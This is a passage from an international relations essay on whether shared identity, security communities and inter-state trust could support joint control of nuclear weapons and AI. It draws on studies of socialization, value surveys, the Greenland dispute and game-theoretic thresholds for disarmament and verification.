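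A simpler explanation for the same numbers is that officials may think less of leaders who have just broken up their department, without having changed their minds about Europe. The survey questions included whether the Commission's political leaders should become the government of the European Union. Murdoch and colleagues also acknowledge that their surveys cannot show whether new beliefs have replaced old ones or are added to them only while someone remains in the group. In the latter case, an official may lose the new beliefs when she returns to her national ministry.

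### From officials to governments

An official's sincere change of mind does not by itself change her country's policy. *Intergovernmental Organizations and the Determinants of Member State Interest Convergence* (Bondanella, 2009) points out that she must also take the idea home and change how her government defines its interests. If her minister ignores her, the organization has socialized only the official.

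In *Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence*, Bearce and Bondanella (2007) studied pairs of countries and found that belonging to the same organizations made their interests more similar over time, both worldwide and within regions. The pattern fitted a slow process better than a quick response to new information. Organizations with little structure had no such effect. The effect was also weaker when one country was much more powerful than the other, which they relate to the argument that great powers often use organizations to coerce others.

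Bondanella's dissertation found that intergovernmental organizations brought their members closer when they had more internal bodies and covered more issues, which gave officials more occasions to meet. *Intergovernmental Organizations, Interaction, and Member State Interest Convergence* (Taninchev 2015), written by the same scholar under her later name, attributes this to the additional chances officials get to persuade one another. A common culture seemed to strengthen the effect. A similar political system did the opposite of what Bondanella had expected, which is a problem for the idea that a worldwide "we" should start among democracies.

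Her measure of a state's interests came from votes in the UN General Assembly, which are a poor guide to what a government believes. Chelotti, Dasandi and Jankin (2022), in *Do intergovernmental organizations have a socialization effect on member state preferences?*, note that donors use foreign aid to influence votes. EU members also coordinate their votes on almost every issue. One German official described how others lobbied Cyprus when it wanted to abstain on a resolution about Georgia, telling its representatives that they were blocking consensus. If Cyprus gives in, its voting record becomes more like Germany's even though its opinion hasn't changed.

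Chelotti and colleagues therefore turned to the speeches that leaders give at the UN each September. EU diplomats told them in interviews that governments write these speeches without consulting one another. The researchers used a computer method that places a speech between two others by comparing how often each word appears. One scale ran from the EU's speeches to Russia's and another from the EU's to America's.

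New members' speeches moved towards the EU's position after they joined, with no sign of a general return to their earlier positions. The timing mattered most because a country has the strongest reason to please the EU while it is applying, when the EU can still turn it away. Applicants that were only pretending to agree should have drifted back once they were in. The countries that joined in 2004 also began to talk more about the values that the EU says guide its foreign policy.

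This study separates belief from reward better than the others, but a government gives up very little by making a speech. An overall trend can also hide exceptions such as Hungary, which joined the EU in 2004 and later, under Viktor Orbán, blocked common EU positions on both Russia and China. The result is hard to extend to the whole world because countries that join the EU have applied for membership and accepted its rules, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing is applying to join a group run by the other.

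### Are the world's publics growing more alike?

Governments answer to their publics, at least to some degree, so there would be more hope for a thick world society if ordinary people's values were converging. The World Values Survey has covered family, religion, morality and politics in many countries since 1981. Its first seven waves include 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part more than once, and on the whole their answers have moved apart.

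Of 40 values that the survey tracked, 27 diverged. Countries differed most sharply over tolerance and personal freedom. The spread between national averages grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 per cent on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. Between the first and latest surveys in each country, the share of people who named obedience fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

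The divergence has slowed and neighbouring countries have become more alike, which makes the picture less bleak for those who hope for a world community. Among 33 countries with data from all three decades, there was no clear difference between the 2000s and the 2010s. Values seem to be converging within regions while the regions grow apart.

These values may not matter much for controlling weapons. Australians and Pakistanis can disagree about divorce and still both want to ban a terrible technology. A thin society could survive much disagreement about family life. The figures are a much greater problem for a thick society, because people have diverged on deep values.

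Surveys that ask directly about global identity are more encouraging. In a 2016 GlobeScan poll across 18 countries, 51 per cent of respondents said they saw themselves more as global citizens than as citizens of their own country. In China 71 per cent did, compared with 30 per cent in Germany. Yet Germany did not behave as the more nationalistic of the two countries over the following decade. People may call themselves global citizens because they follow world news, do business abroad or care about the climate, none of which implies that they would accept a vote that went against their own country.

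A government's position can also change much faster than its people's values. In March 2022, 141 states, including the United States, voted in the UN General Assembly to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In February 2025, only 93 voted for a Ukrainian resolution that again held Russia responsible, and the United States joined Russia in voting against it. Americans had elected a new president between the two votes, but their values had not changed. Governments can also converge when their publics do not, as when diplomats sign a human rights treaty that few people at home have heard of.

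The theory that shared values could control nuclear weapons and AI requires values to converge among both governments and publics. An election or a coup can end an agreement that only governments support. Even when publics agree, leaders who fear a rival may build the weapon anyway, especially in a country where the public has no say.

### One world society or several?

Some sociologists think that a world society has been forming for a long time, and that questions about divorce and obedience don't measure it. John Meyer and his colleagues imagined the discovery of an unknown society on a remote island. They predicted that it would soon have a modern state with the usual ministries, schools, official statistics and citizens' rights, and would join the United Nations, because the rest of the world takes for granted that a proper country has these things. Finnemore and Sikkink relate this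 similarity to past norm cascades, which gave states new duties and individuals new rights as a matter of course.

The thought experiment is persuasive because something like it has happened. Dozens of colonies became independent in the twentieth century, and nearly all of them organized themselves in this way despite their very different histories. But Meyer recognized that states often adopt the form without the practice. A constitution may promise free speech, for example, in a country whose police arrest critics. States that resemble each other are also not necessarily loyal to each other. The islanders would probably set up a defence ministry too, because a country is expected to have one.

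Barry Buzan, a leading member of the English School, expects a world of several powerful cultures. For two centuries the West held most of the wealth and power and could present its values as the only modern ones. As China, India and other countries gain wealth and power, they also gain the confidence to be modern in their own way. Buzan calls the result deep pluralism, because cultural authority becomes as dispersed as military and economic strength. He does not think this has to end in war. Great powers could accept their differences and work together on shared dangers, or they could fight over whose values should prevail.

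The survey data fit Buzan's picture better than they fit a single world community, since values have converged within regions and diverged between them. Meyer could reply that the data concern opinions, whereas his theory is mainly about institutions. Buzan and Meyer may both be right, because states can have similar institutions, such as government ministries, and still hold different values. They would then form only a thin society, much like the one that exists today.

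Childhood may partly explain why so much contact has produced so little common loyalty. Hooghe notes that children know their nationality by the age of six or seven, and that schools, parents, churches and the media then teach them politics within one country. Few people grow up in more than one or two countries, and no institution with comparable reach raises children as members of the world. International organizations generally reach people much later, when their views are harder to change, and reach only a tiny share of the population.

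Power is another part of the answer, because governments control the schools, the police and the taxes and have little reason to encourage a loyalty that might compete with loyalty to the state. European governments gave up some authority to common institutions, but most people there still felt more attached to their country than to Europe.

### How norms lose their hold

People go on arguing about a norm after internalization, the last stage of its life cycle. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is right. Two governments that disagree about whether a certain device counts as a land mine both accept the ban, and their argument may make it clearer. A government that says armies should be free to use mines is challenging the ban itself, and the norm is at risk if others begin to agree.

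States have recently begun to leave the land-mine ban, one of Finnemore and Sikkink's two main examples of a cascade. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. Their governments said that the military threat had grown and that their armies needed every available means of defence, but did not say that they had been wrong about what mines do to civilians.

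These five countries belong to the European Union, where the evidence that membership changes governments is strongest. They did not fear one another, and their ties to other members were as close as ever, but they abandoned a norm they had shared for years because a state outside the group did not share it. Members of a worldwide community would face the same problem until every state had joined.

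Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay in the treaty. It had hosted the talks that produced the text, and its government argued that withdrawals would weaken the ban everywhere. Norway may have stayed because it held the norm more deeply than the states that left. It may also have stayed because mines would be less useful on its border with Russia, which is short and lies in the Arctic.

By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, the norm against mines survives even in the countries that left the treaty. Their governments explained themselves at length and promised to respect the other laws of war, which they would not have needed to do if nobody objected to mines. But a norm cascade can reverse for the same reasons it spread. Governments joined partly because respectable states were joining and they did not want to look like outcasts. Now that five respectable democracies have left, another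 government that wants mines has less reason to fear looking like an outcast.

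## Regions where war between neighbours became unthinkable

Poland and Lithuania fought over Vilnius after the First World War, but when both left the land-mine treaty, neither worried that the other would mine their shared border. Governments in several parts of the world have also stopped preparing for war with neighbours they used to fight. These regions are the best evidence for the constructivist hope, because the change has already happened there.

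### Deutsch's security communities

In 1957 the political scientist Karl Deutsch and seven colleagues published *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area*, the first large study of such regions, which they called security communities. *Security Communities and the Problem of Domestic Instability* (Nathan 2004) quotes the definition, in which members have "a real assurance" that they will settle their disputes without fighting. However long they have been at peace, members must also expect it to continue and so make no preparations to fight each other.

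Most of the cases in the study came from European and American history. They included successes, such as the union of England and Scotland, and failures, such as the Habsburg Empire and the American union that broke apart in 1861.

Deutsch's group called a security community amalgamated if its members had merged under one government, as the thirteen American colonies did, and pluralistic if they stayed independent, like the United States and Canada. A pluralistic community needed much less to succeed. Its members' main political values had to be compatible, and their governments had to respond to each other's needs quickly and without violence. A merger also needed capable administration, a distinctive way of life, people who moved easily between regions and classes, a political elite open to newcomers, and a population that accepted the common institutions and stayed loyal to them.

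The group also found pluralistic communities easier to preserve. One reason may be that a common government gives people something new to fight over. Norway and Sweden shared a king from 1814 and came close to war when Norway left the union in 1905, but their relations as separate countries have been reliably friendly. The finding is encouraging for anyone who hopes to keep the peace without a world state.

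Deutsch thought that communication holds communities together, so his group measured trade and mail between countries and compared them with the flows inside each country. Both are easy to measure, but an increase in letters does not show whether the people writing them have begun to think of each other as "we".

### From first contact to a mature community

Few scholars followed Deutsch during the Cold War, when talk of a community of states sounded romantic. In 1998 Adler and Barnett, in *Security Communities*, revived his idea and tried to explain how such a community develops. They also corrected a circularity in his work, since Deutsch had partly defined the sense of community by the expectation of peace it was supposed to explain. Adler and Barnett instead looked for shared identities and values, direct dealings in many areas of life, and a willingness to help without demanding an immediate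 return.

In their model, something such as a common enemy, a new technology or an economic change first gives states a reason to work together. They do not need to trust each other yet. What happens next depends partly on power and ideas. A strong state can reward cooperation and punish refusal, but it can also attract others that want to share its safety and wealth, as Western Europe attracted the former communist countries. The states also need some shared ideas about how governments should behave. Meanwhile, their people trade and travel, their officials meet in common organizations, and both may learn to see their foreign counterparts differently.

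Trust and a shared identity grow out of dealings between states and strengthen each other. Adler and Barnett define trust as believing despite uncertainty, and think states need a little of it before they can form a "we". Their example of deep trust is that France's allies did not see a threat to their survival when France left NATO's military command in the 1960s and kept its own nuclear weapons.

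Adler and Barnett describe three phases through which states come to rule out war with each other. In the nascent phase, states coordinate their policies and set up organizations to check that everyone keeps their promises. In the ascendant phase, they share intelligence and buy weapons on the assumption that the others will help to defend them. They rely less on inspection and may begin to dismantle the bodies that carry it out. In the mature phase, they share an identity and find it hard to imagine fighting each other. This order is useful for controlling a dangerous technology because no state has to begin by trusting the others without checks.

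We can recognize a mature community by what its members do. They don't fortify their borders or include each other in their worst-case war plans. They make decisions by common consent, agree about who threatens them, and speak of themselves as a community. A loosely coupled community goes no further, but in a tightly coupled one, members also defend each other, combine parts of their armed forces, let citizens move freely and give common bodies some authority over their laws.

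Nearly all the contributors to the book found that their region departed from this model in some way. Ole Wæver's chapter on Europe described how the Nordic countries became a security community without most of these steps. These countries had fought some fifty international or civil wars in five centuries, but in the twentieth century they peacefully settled several disputes of the kind that often lead to war, including rival Danish and Norwegian claims to Greenland. They had no common security organization, and their dealings with each other were not exceptionally extensive.

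Wæver draws on the peace researcher Håkan Wiberg, who attributes much of the Nordic peace to luck. In the settlement after the Napoleonic wars, Norway passed from Denmark to Sweden, and Finland from Sweden to Russia. Each later sought independence from a fairly recent ruler, rather than one that had held it for centuries and saw it as an essential part of the realm. A Nordic identity developed alongside the peace, or partly because of it, and then helped to preserve it. If this is right, a shared identity can preserve a peace it did not create, but governments elsewhere cannot count on the same luck.

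The North American case also partly reverses the expected order, because disarmament there helped to create trust. Sean Shore, another contributor, argued that demilitarization forced Americans and Canadians to rethink their beliefs about each other. They then began to celebrate their "undefended border" and to speak of a peaceful North America that differed from Europe.

### France and Germany after 1945

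France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945. After the third, French leaders feared a German recovery at least as much as they feared the Soviet Union, and hoped to keep Germany weak and control its industrial heartland, the Ruhr. But the United States and Britain wanted West Germany to recover, especially as their conflict with Moscow grew. The historian Alan Milward, whom Wæver quotes, thought the French found a better policy because the German threat "simply would not go away" and they could not achieve their original aims.

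American protection made that policy much less risky. With American troops in Europe and the NATO alliance in place from 1949, France could let Germany rebuild without facing it alone, and West Germany could accept limits on its power without being exposed to a Soviet attack. In the example of states A and B, A had to be about 96 per cent sure that B would hold back when being the only one without the weapon was worth −20. If a protector raises that payoff to 1, A needs to be only 50 per cent sure.

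In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a joint authority. The plan came from Jean Monnet, a French official who had written in 1943 that Europe would have no peace if its states rebuilt themselves on national sovereignty. Arms makers needed coal and steel, so a joint authority would make it hard for either country to prepare for war without the other noticing. Schuman said that war between them would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Six countries joined the resulting European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952.

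An attempt to share armies failed in 1954, when the French parliament rejected the European Defence Community that the French government had proposed. West Germany joined NATO the following year. The six countries then turned to trade and founded the European Economic Community in 1957. After that, their ministers spent far more time arguing about tariffs and farm prices than about each other's armies. Wæver calls this desecuritization, meaning that governments stop treating a matter as a question of survival and handle it through ordinary politics. In 1965 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew France from the Community's main meetings for months in a dispute over its powers, but the dispute did not lead France and Germany to prepare for war.

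Wæver thinks that the French and Germans kept their national identities but made "Europe" part of the story each nation told about itself. French leaders could present a stronger Europe as a way for France to remain important in the world, while German leaders could present it as a place where borders mattered less. A government that abandoned European integration would have to find a new account of its country's purpose.

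Constructivists hope that states will first develop a shared identity and trust, and then put dangerous technology under joint control. France and Germany put the materials of war under joint control within seven years of the fighting, when they had little shared identity or trust. Wæver also thinks the East–West conflict made war among Western European countries almost unthinkable from the start, so a shared identity cannot have started the peace.

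An idea may still have helped to start integration between France and Germany. Burai and Hofmann, in *Constructivism and Peaceful Change*, cite Craig Parsons, who argued that a particular idea of integration turned the two enemies into partners. His claim is about what some leaders believed. It could be true even if most French people still disliked Germans in 1950, because a few people with enough authority can build an institution before their countries feel like a community.

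Even in this very successful case, France did not give up the bomb. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960 and still controls its arsenal alone. Germans do not expect France to use these weapons against them, so trust has made the weapons much less frightening but has not removed them.

### A weaker community in Southeast Asia

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 1967, soon after Indonesia ended an armed campaign against Malaysia. Most of the founders had authoritarian governments, and all five promised not to interfere in each other's internal affairs. They preferred quiet consultation and consensus to binding rules, a style they called the ASEAN way. Amitav Acharya, who studied the group for Adler and Barnett's book, thought these habits had begun to give its members a common identity without liberal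 values. The five founders have not gone to war with each other since.

ASEAN now has eleven members, and it shows far fewer of the signs of maturity than France and Germany do.

| Sign | France and Germany | ASEAN |
|---|---|---|
| Borders | Neither army guards the border against the other | Thai and Cambodian troops face each other over disputed land |
| Common threat | Both see Russia as the main military danger | Members disagree about how dangerous China is |
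| Armed forces | Both belong to NATO's command and share a brigade | Forces train together but have no joint command |
| Movement | Citizens may live and work in either country | Many citizens can visit without a visa but cannot freely settle |
| Authority | A common court can rule against either government | Members rely on consensus and have no comparable court |

Thailand and Cambodia have met as fellow members of ASEAN since 1999, but this has not made war between them unthinkable. In July 2025 they fought for five days with artillery, rockets and aircraft. Dozens of people died and about 300,000 fled their homes. Malaysia, which then chaired ASEAN, hosted the truce talks, but President Trump had also threatened to stop trade negotiations with both countries if they went on fighting. Heavy fighting broke out again in December.

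Nathan would set a still higher standard by also requiring that people be safe from large-scale violence inside their own countries. He argues that civil wars send rebels across borders and destroy trust between governments. In 1998 one scholar called Africa's Great Lakes region an embryonic security community because Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo had formed an alliance. That August, Uganda and Rwanda turned on the Democratic Republic of Congo and tried to bring down its government. By 2000 their armies had also fought each other on Congolese soil. By Nathan's standard, ASEAN cannot be a security community during Myanmar's civil war. A worldwide community would be even harder to achieve, because there is nearly always a civil war somewhere.

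### What else could explain the peace?

Western Europe changed in so many ways after 1945 that almost every theory of peace can explain why its states stopped fighting each other. They had a common enemy and an American protector. They were democracies, traded heavily with each other and lived under the threat of nuclear war. Stephen Walt, a realist, considers shared identity a "weak reed" by comparison, because loyalties can change quickly and peoples who share an identity often quarrel bitterly.

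A common enemy, the Soviet Union, better explains why peace began among Western European states than why it lasted. In 1990 the realist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to its old rivalries once the Cold War order ended. The Soviet Union collapsed the next year, and France and Germany did not arm against each other in the decades before Russia again looked like a serious danger to them. But American troops stayed, so nobody has yet seen how Western Europe would behave with neither a Soviet threat nor American protection.

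Each of the other explanations also fits at least one case poorly. Democracy does not explain the peace among ASEAN's founders, and trade did not stop France and Germany from fighting in 1914. Nuclear deterrence does not explain how the Nordic countries became peaceful, because they did so before nuclear weapons existed. Deterrence could explain why Germany does not attack France, but not why Germany, which has no nuclear weapons, has so little fear of France's.

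These exceptions do not prove that shared identity explains the peace, because different regions may be peaceful for different reasons, as Adler and Barnett accept. Suppose that France and Germany had a 95 per cent chance of staying at peace over the last three decades if shared identity worked alongside all the other causes, and a 90 per cent chance from the other causes alone. Their peace would then only slightly support the view that identity mattered. The lack of fear is better evidence for identity, since states that avoided war only because they had too much to lose would still watch each other's armies.

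### Could the whole world do the same?

Some of these causes could not work worldwide. Europeans accepted American leadership, but neither the United States nor China would accept the other as its protector. Trade already covers most of the world. Democracy could spread further in principle, but Russia and China show no sign of adopting it. Nuclear deterrence already operates between the great powers, but if it is what keeps the peace, giving up nuclear weapons would remove the cause of that peace.

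A common identity raises a similar problem. Adler and Barnett write that people with a collective identity see themselves as a group in relation to other groups, and a community of all humanity would have no outsiders. Constructivists can reply that the outsider need not be a country. In Wæver's account, Europe's main enemy after the Cold War was its own past, because leaders argued that without integration the continent would return to rivalry and war. Humanity might unite in the same way against its history of world wars and the bombing of Hiroshima, or against a shared danger.

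The 1990s give this reply some support, because Western Europeans created the European Union and a common currency when they had no strong enemy. However, they were extending an existing community, and many of their leaders had lived through the Second World War as children or young adults. Few people now remember Hiroshima, and no one remembers a catastrophe caused by AI. People can fear something that has never happened, but it is harder to build a shared identity on that fear than on memories of ruined cities and dead relatives.

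A community of all states would have one advantage over a regional one, because no government could say, as France can now, that it needs nuclear weapons against outsiders.

### How a community comes apart

Adler and Barnett wrote that they would not be completely surprised if some existing communities "crumbled suddenly". The contacts and ideas that build a community can also divide it, for example when citizens feel they are paying for a union they never wanted. The surest sign of decline is a loss of trust, which can come long before any fighting.

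Wæver describes how such a community might break down. When a leader calls something a matter of national security, he claims that the country's survival is at stake and that ordinary rules no longer bind him. If he says this about a partner's territory or trade, he can break the habits of restraint the community depends on. Other members may then respond in the same way.

Relations between the United States and its allies in 2025 and 2026 fit this description well. In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs on European goods and repeatedly said that Canada should become the fifty-first American state. His vice-president, JD Vance, told a conference in Munich that Europe's retreat from values it shared with the United States worried him more than Russia or China did. The allies no longer agreed about who threatened them. In December Denmark's military intelligence service wrote that the United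 States no longer ruled out using force, even against allies.

The dispute over Greenland became acute in January 2026, when Trump renewed his demand for the island soon after American forces had captured Venezuela's president. The Egmont Institute's *Navigating the Greenland Crisis* reports that Denmark's prime minister said an American attack would effectively end NATO. According to the Pulaski Foundation, Denmark and other European countries sent small teams to Greenland to prepare a military exercise, and Trump threatened tariffs against the countries that took part. The official purpose was Arctic security, but allied soldiers on the island would also have made seizing it riskier.

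On 21 January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Trump ruled out force. Within hours he had also dropped the tariffs and announced the outline of a deal, according to a scholar of transatlantic relations writing for American University (2026). The three governments agreed on a full text in September. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* reaffirms Danish sovereignty and lets the United States expand its existing base and open defence areas at two more sites. If officials cannot agree on a further site within 90 days, the question goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers. Trump, however, said the deal gave America "permanent control over security" in Greenland (CBS News, *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S*). The Danish parliament ratified the agreement unanimously in November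 (Jacobsen and Little, 2026, *Denmark ratifies Trump deal over Greenland, hoping to end conflict*).

A defender of mature security communities could call this a success, since nobody fired a shot and Denmark kept its sovereignty over Greenland. An analysis from the European Leadership Network argued that a seizure was always unlikely, partly because only Congress could have made Greenland an American territory. The Nordic countries also had serious disputes, including one over Greenland, and their community survived.

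But members of a security community must neither fight each other nor expect or prepare for violence from each other. Denmark's intelligence service had judged that an ally might use force, and its prime minister had publicly discussed a possible American attack. By this definition, the security community between Denmark and the United States broke down, at least for a time. Wendt's claim that friends do not become rivals without a large outside shock also looks weaker, because the main change in Washington had been an ordinary election.

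We also cannot tell whether fellow feeling played any part in Trump's retreat. A president with no loyalty to Denmark might have done the same to avoid a trade war and keep access to American bases. Gricius and Larsen wrote in March that the change of tone at Davos had not settled the underlying questions (*Greenland, the United States and Arctic security*, 2026). Besch argued that Europeans could not go back to relying so heavily on the United States (*The Greenland Episode Must Be a Lesson for Europe and NATO*, 2026).

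No similar fear arose between France and Germany in these years. They are much more equal in power, and both have accepted common laws and a court that can rule against them. The United States protected Denmark for decades without accepting such limits, so Denmark depended much more on the goodwill of whoever won the next American election.

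## How much trust giving up a dangerous technology would take

Disarmament may require much more trust than an alliance does. When Denmark began to doubt the United States, it had time to send soldiers to Greenland, gather support from its neighbours and negotiate. A state that had given up its nuclear weapons and then learned that a rival had secretly kept some might not have time to respond.

### What trust between states means

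The game theorist Andrew Kydd treats trust as a belief about what the other side wants. A trusts B if it believes that B "prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own cooperation" (quoted in Wheeler 2008). We can write the strength of this belief as a probability, which A can revise as B acts. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that states can reassure each other with costly signals, which work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

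Suppose that A is 60 per cent sure that B is faithful, and B then pulls its troops back from the border. If a faithful B would do this nine times in ten and a deceitful B only once in ten, A should now be about 93 per cent sure. A second, equally informative concession would make A more than 99 per cent sure. But a deceitful state that has made one concession to win A's confidence will probably make another, so A may learn much less from the second. There is also little evidence on how well such reassurance works in practice, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) noted when they tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments.

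Brian Rathbun thinks that some people trust before they have this sort of evidence. *Before Hegemony* (Rathbun 2011) distinguishes the strategic trust that Kydd describes from generalized trust, a belief about how trustworthy others are in general. In his account, trust comes before international institutions, because leaders who already have generalized trust build them while others in the same position hold back. In Kydd's terms, generalized trust sets the probability that A starts with before it knows much about B. This can get cooperation going, but it isn't evidence about B in particular, and it may disappear when the party that holds it loses an election.

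Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler object that trust built on self-interest is hardly trust at all. They draw on the philosopher Martin Hollis, who distinguished two kinds of trust. Trusting a pilot to land the plane safely is a prediction, while trusting a friend means expecting them to do what is right even when they could gain by letting us down. In Wheeler's later work, this second, deeper kind of trust involves much the same change of identity as friendship does in Wendt's account, and each side stops calculating the risk of betrayal.

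The objection is only partly fair to Kydd, whose definition leaves open why B prefers to cooperate. The reason could be loyalty. Still, A has good reason to care about B's motive, because a partner that cooperates only while it benefits may stop when circumstances change.

This is roughly the difference between thin and thick trust. Thin trust rests on B's incentives and on inspection, and it often covers only one subject. Washington and Moscow could rely on it to limit their missiles while supporting opposite sides in wars elsewhere. Thick trust rests on B's character and a shared identity, so it covers many subjects and does not depend on inspection. It also survives bad news. If American analysts learned that a British laboratory had ordered unusual equipment, they would probably look for an innocent explanation, but they would suspect a weapon if the laboratory were North Korean.

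### How sure a state would have to be

The earlier example of states A and B follows a general rule. Let *L* be what A loses if it keeps faith while B cheats, compared with cheating too. Let *G* be what A gains by keeping faith with a faithful B instead of cheating. If A thinks that B will keep faith with probability *p*, restraint brings an expected gain of *pG* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. A should therefore hold back if

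*p* ≥ *L* / (*L* + *G*).

In the first version of the example, *G* was 1 and *L* was 2, so the threshold was two-thirds. The rule applies only if *G* is positive, meaning that A prefers mutual restraint to owning the weapon alone.

For a weapon that could destroy a country, *L* may be far larger than *G*. If *L* is 99 and *G* is 1, A must be 99 per cent sure that B will keep its word. American military chiefs once said that even a 99 per cent guarantee was not enough, which makes sense if they thought *L* was more than 99 times *G*.

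With such a high threshold, a single unfavourable report can be enough to make a state rearm. Suppose A is exactly 99 per cent sure that B is not cheating, and then receives a report that is five times as likely if B is cheating. A's confidence falls to about 95 per cent, so it should rearm. To remain disarmed after the report, A would have to start out about 99.8 per cent sure. Satellites and informants are sometimes wrong, so A would almost certainly receive some reports like this over the years even if B never cheated.

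Nine states have nuclear weapons, so each would have to trust the other eight. Suppose that A gains *G* only if all eight comply and loses *L* if even one cheats, and that the eight decide independently. The chance that all eight comply is then *p*⁸, which has to reach 99 per cent, so A must be about 99.87 per cent sure of each state. If A were only 99 per cent sure of each, it would be about 92 per cent sure that all eight would comply. For a technology that any of the other 192 members of the United Nations could build, A would have to be about 99.995 per cent sure of each.

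The assumption that states act independently is questionable, since they watch one another and might break an agreement together. If all eight were certain to act alike, A would need to be only 99 per cent sure of each. But A would then find it harder to be that sure of any one state, because whether that state kept the agreement would depend on whether the other seven did.

States could try to reach these levels gradually. Kydd (2000), in *Overcoming Mistrust*, found that small first gestures can build cooperation even in a game with many players, and *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* recommends a series of agreements in which each side tests the other's good faith at limited risk. A small step keeps *L* low, so A can take it without much trust. Gradual steps help less when A is about to dismantle its last warheads. A state that hopes to be the only one left with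 nuclear weapons has a strong reason to behave well until then, so its good record is weaker evidence of good faith than it seems.

### Inspection as a substitute for thick trust

Inspection helps if it detects cheating early enough for A to respond. Suppose inspectors catch B in time nine times in ten, and A can then rearm and avoid the whole loss. A's average loss from B's cheating falls from 99 to 9.9, and the threshold falls to about 91 per cent. The table below shows the threshold for better and worse inspectors.

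| Cheating that inspectors catch in time | How sure A must be of B |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 9% |

Inspection can therefore replace strong trust, but only if it is extremely good. Inspectors who catch half of all cheating make almost no difference. If they catch 99 per cent, A could disarm alongside a state that it thinks is as likely to cheat as not. With eight other states and inspectors who catch 90 per cent of cheating, A must still be about 98.8 per cent sure that each one won't cheat.

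The table understates the value of inspection because a state that expects inspectors to catch it has less reason to cheat. It also overstates that value because it treats the damage as always repairable once A learns that B has cheated. A could not count on repairing the damage if B had already hidden a few finished warheads and used them to threaten A while A rearmed.

A also needs less trust if the technology endangers whoever builds it. Suppose the technology might escape control, and this risk lowers every state's payoff by 50 on average if anyone builds it. Cheating on a faithful partner is now much worse for A, so *G* rises from 1 to 51. *L* is still 99, because once B has cheated, A faces the extra danger whether or not it cheats too. A therefore needs to be only 66 per cent sure that B won't cheat. Some scholars model a race for AI as a trust dilemma of roughly this kind. The lower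 threshold helps only if both governments believe the danger is real.

Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) argue in *Trust or verification?* that governments will not accept intrusive inspection unless they already trust each other to some extent, because inspection makes them vulnerable. Their case study is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles. Politicians, by contrast, often present inspection as an alternative to trust. Defending the Obama administration's 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, Secretary of State John Kerry said that nothing in the agreement depended on trust.

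Gorbachev took a political risk by accepting inspections on Soviet soil. In 1986 he ordered his negotiator at a conference in Stockholm to agree to them, although the general staff, the defence ministry and the KGB all objected. The chief of the general staff accused the negotiator of "state treason". The next year Gorbachev also agreed to inspections of the places where the Soviet Union made and stored the missiles. Wheeler and his co-authors attribute these decisions to his growing belief that Reagan would not exploit them.

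Other scholars reply that the Soviet Union had so many other nuclear weapons that it could make the concessions safely. The Soviet generals evidently did not feel that safe. But even if Gorbachev needed to trust Reagan, he did not need to be 99 per cent sure of him, because the Soviet Union could still retaliate if he was wrong. The INF case suggests that states need some trust to begin inspections, but much less than they would need to disarm without inspections.

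Inspections also do little to reassure a government that is already sure the other side will cheat. Some officials in Reagan's first term assumed that the Soviet Union was bound to cheat because it was communist, and they took its apparent compliance as a way of hiding violations. If A reasons like this, no number of clean inspections will raise its confidence.

### Copeland's objection

Inspectors can report what is in B's laboratories but not what its leaders intend. Copeland criticized Wendt in *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism* (2000) for failing to consider how uncertainty affects what states do. He made the same objection to the English School in *A Realist critique of the English School* (2003).

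The objection is partly that A's leaders cannot know what B's leaders intend. A government that is planning an attack will also claim to be peaceful, and it may even appeal to shared norms, as Hitler did in 1938 when he used the principle of self-determination to justify taking Austria and the Sudetenland. Even if B is sincere today, it may become aggressive later, after a change of leadership or a revolution, or because it has grown stronger.

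Copeland accepts that costly signals and international institutions can reduce uncertainty. But costly signals help mainly with uncertainty about the current government, since a leader's concession reveals little about that leader's successors. Doubt about future governments could be enough to prevent disarmament. If A were certain of B's current government but saw a 2 per cent chance that a later one would cheat, A would be only 98 per cent sure of B, which is below the threshold.

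Wendt (1995), in *Constructing International Politics*, replies that people act on probabilities, and gives the example of walking to class without being certain that he will be safe. But he walks in a country with police and courts, and a mugger cannot destroy the whole country. If a state needs to be 99 per cent confident before it gives up a dangerous technology, a risk that most people would ignore in daily life can be enough to make it refuse.

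Constructivists can go further and say that friends do not estimate the risk at all. American planners, for example, do not calculate the probability of a British nuclear attack, because the question never comes up. Vincent Keating and Jan Ruzicka, whom Wheeler and colleagues quote, argue that actors who trust each other feel little or no vulnerability. On this view, Copeland has described relations among states that are not yet friends.

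This describes friendship well, but friends can stop asking a question without having a good answer to it. They may have strong reasons for confidence or may only be used to being safe, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which until something goes wrong.

*The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (2025) models trust as a decision to monitor a partner less once that partner has cooperated enough. Checking less often saves effort and can leave the trusting player better off. People do much the same when they stop counting their change at a familiar shop.

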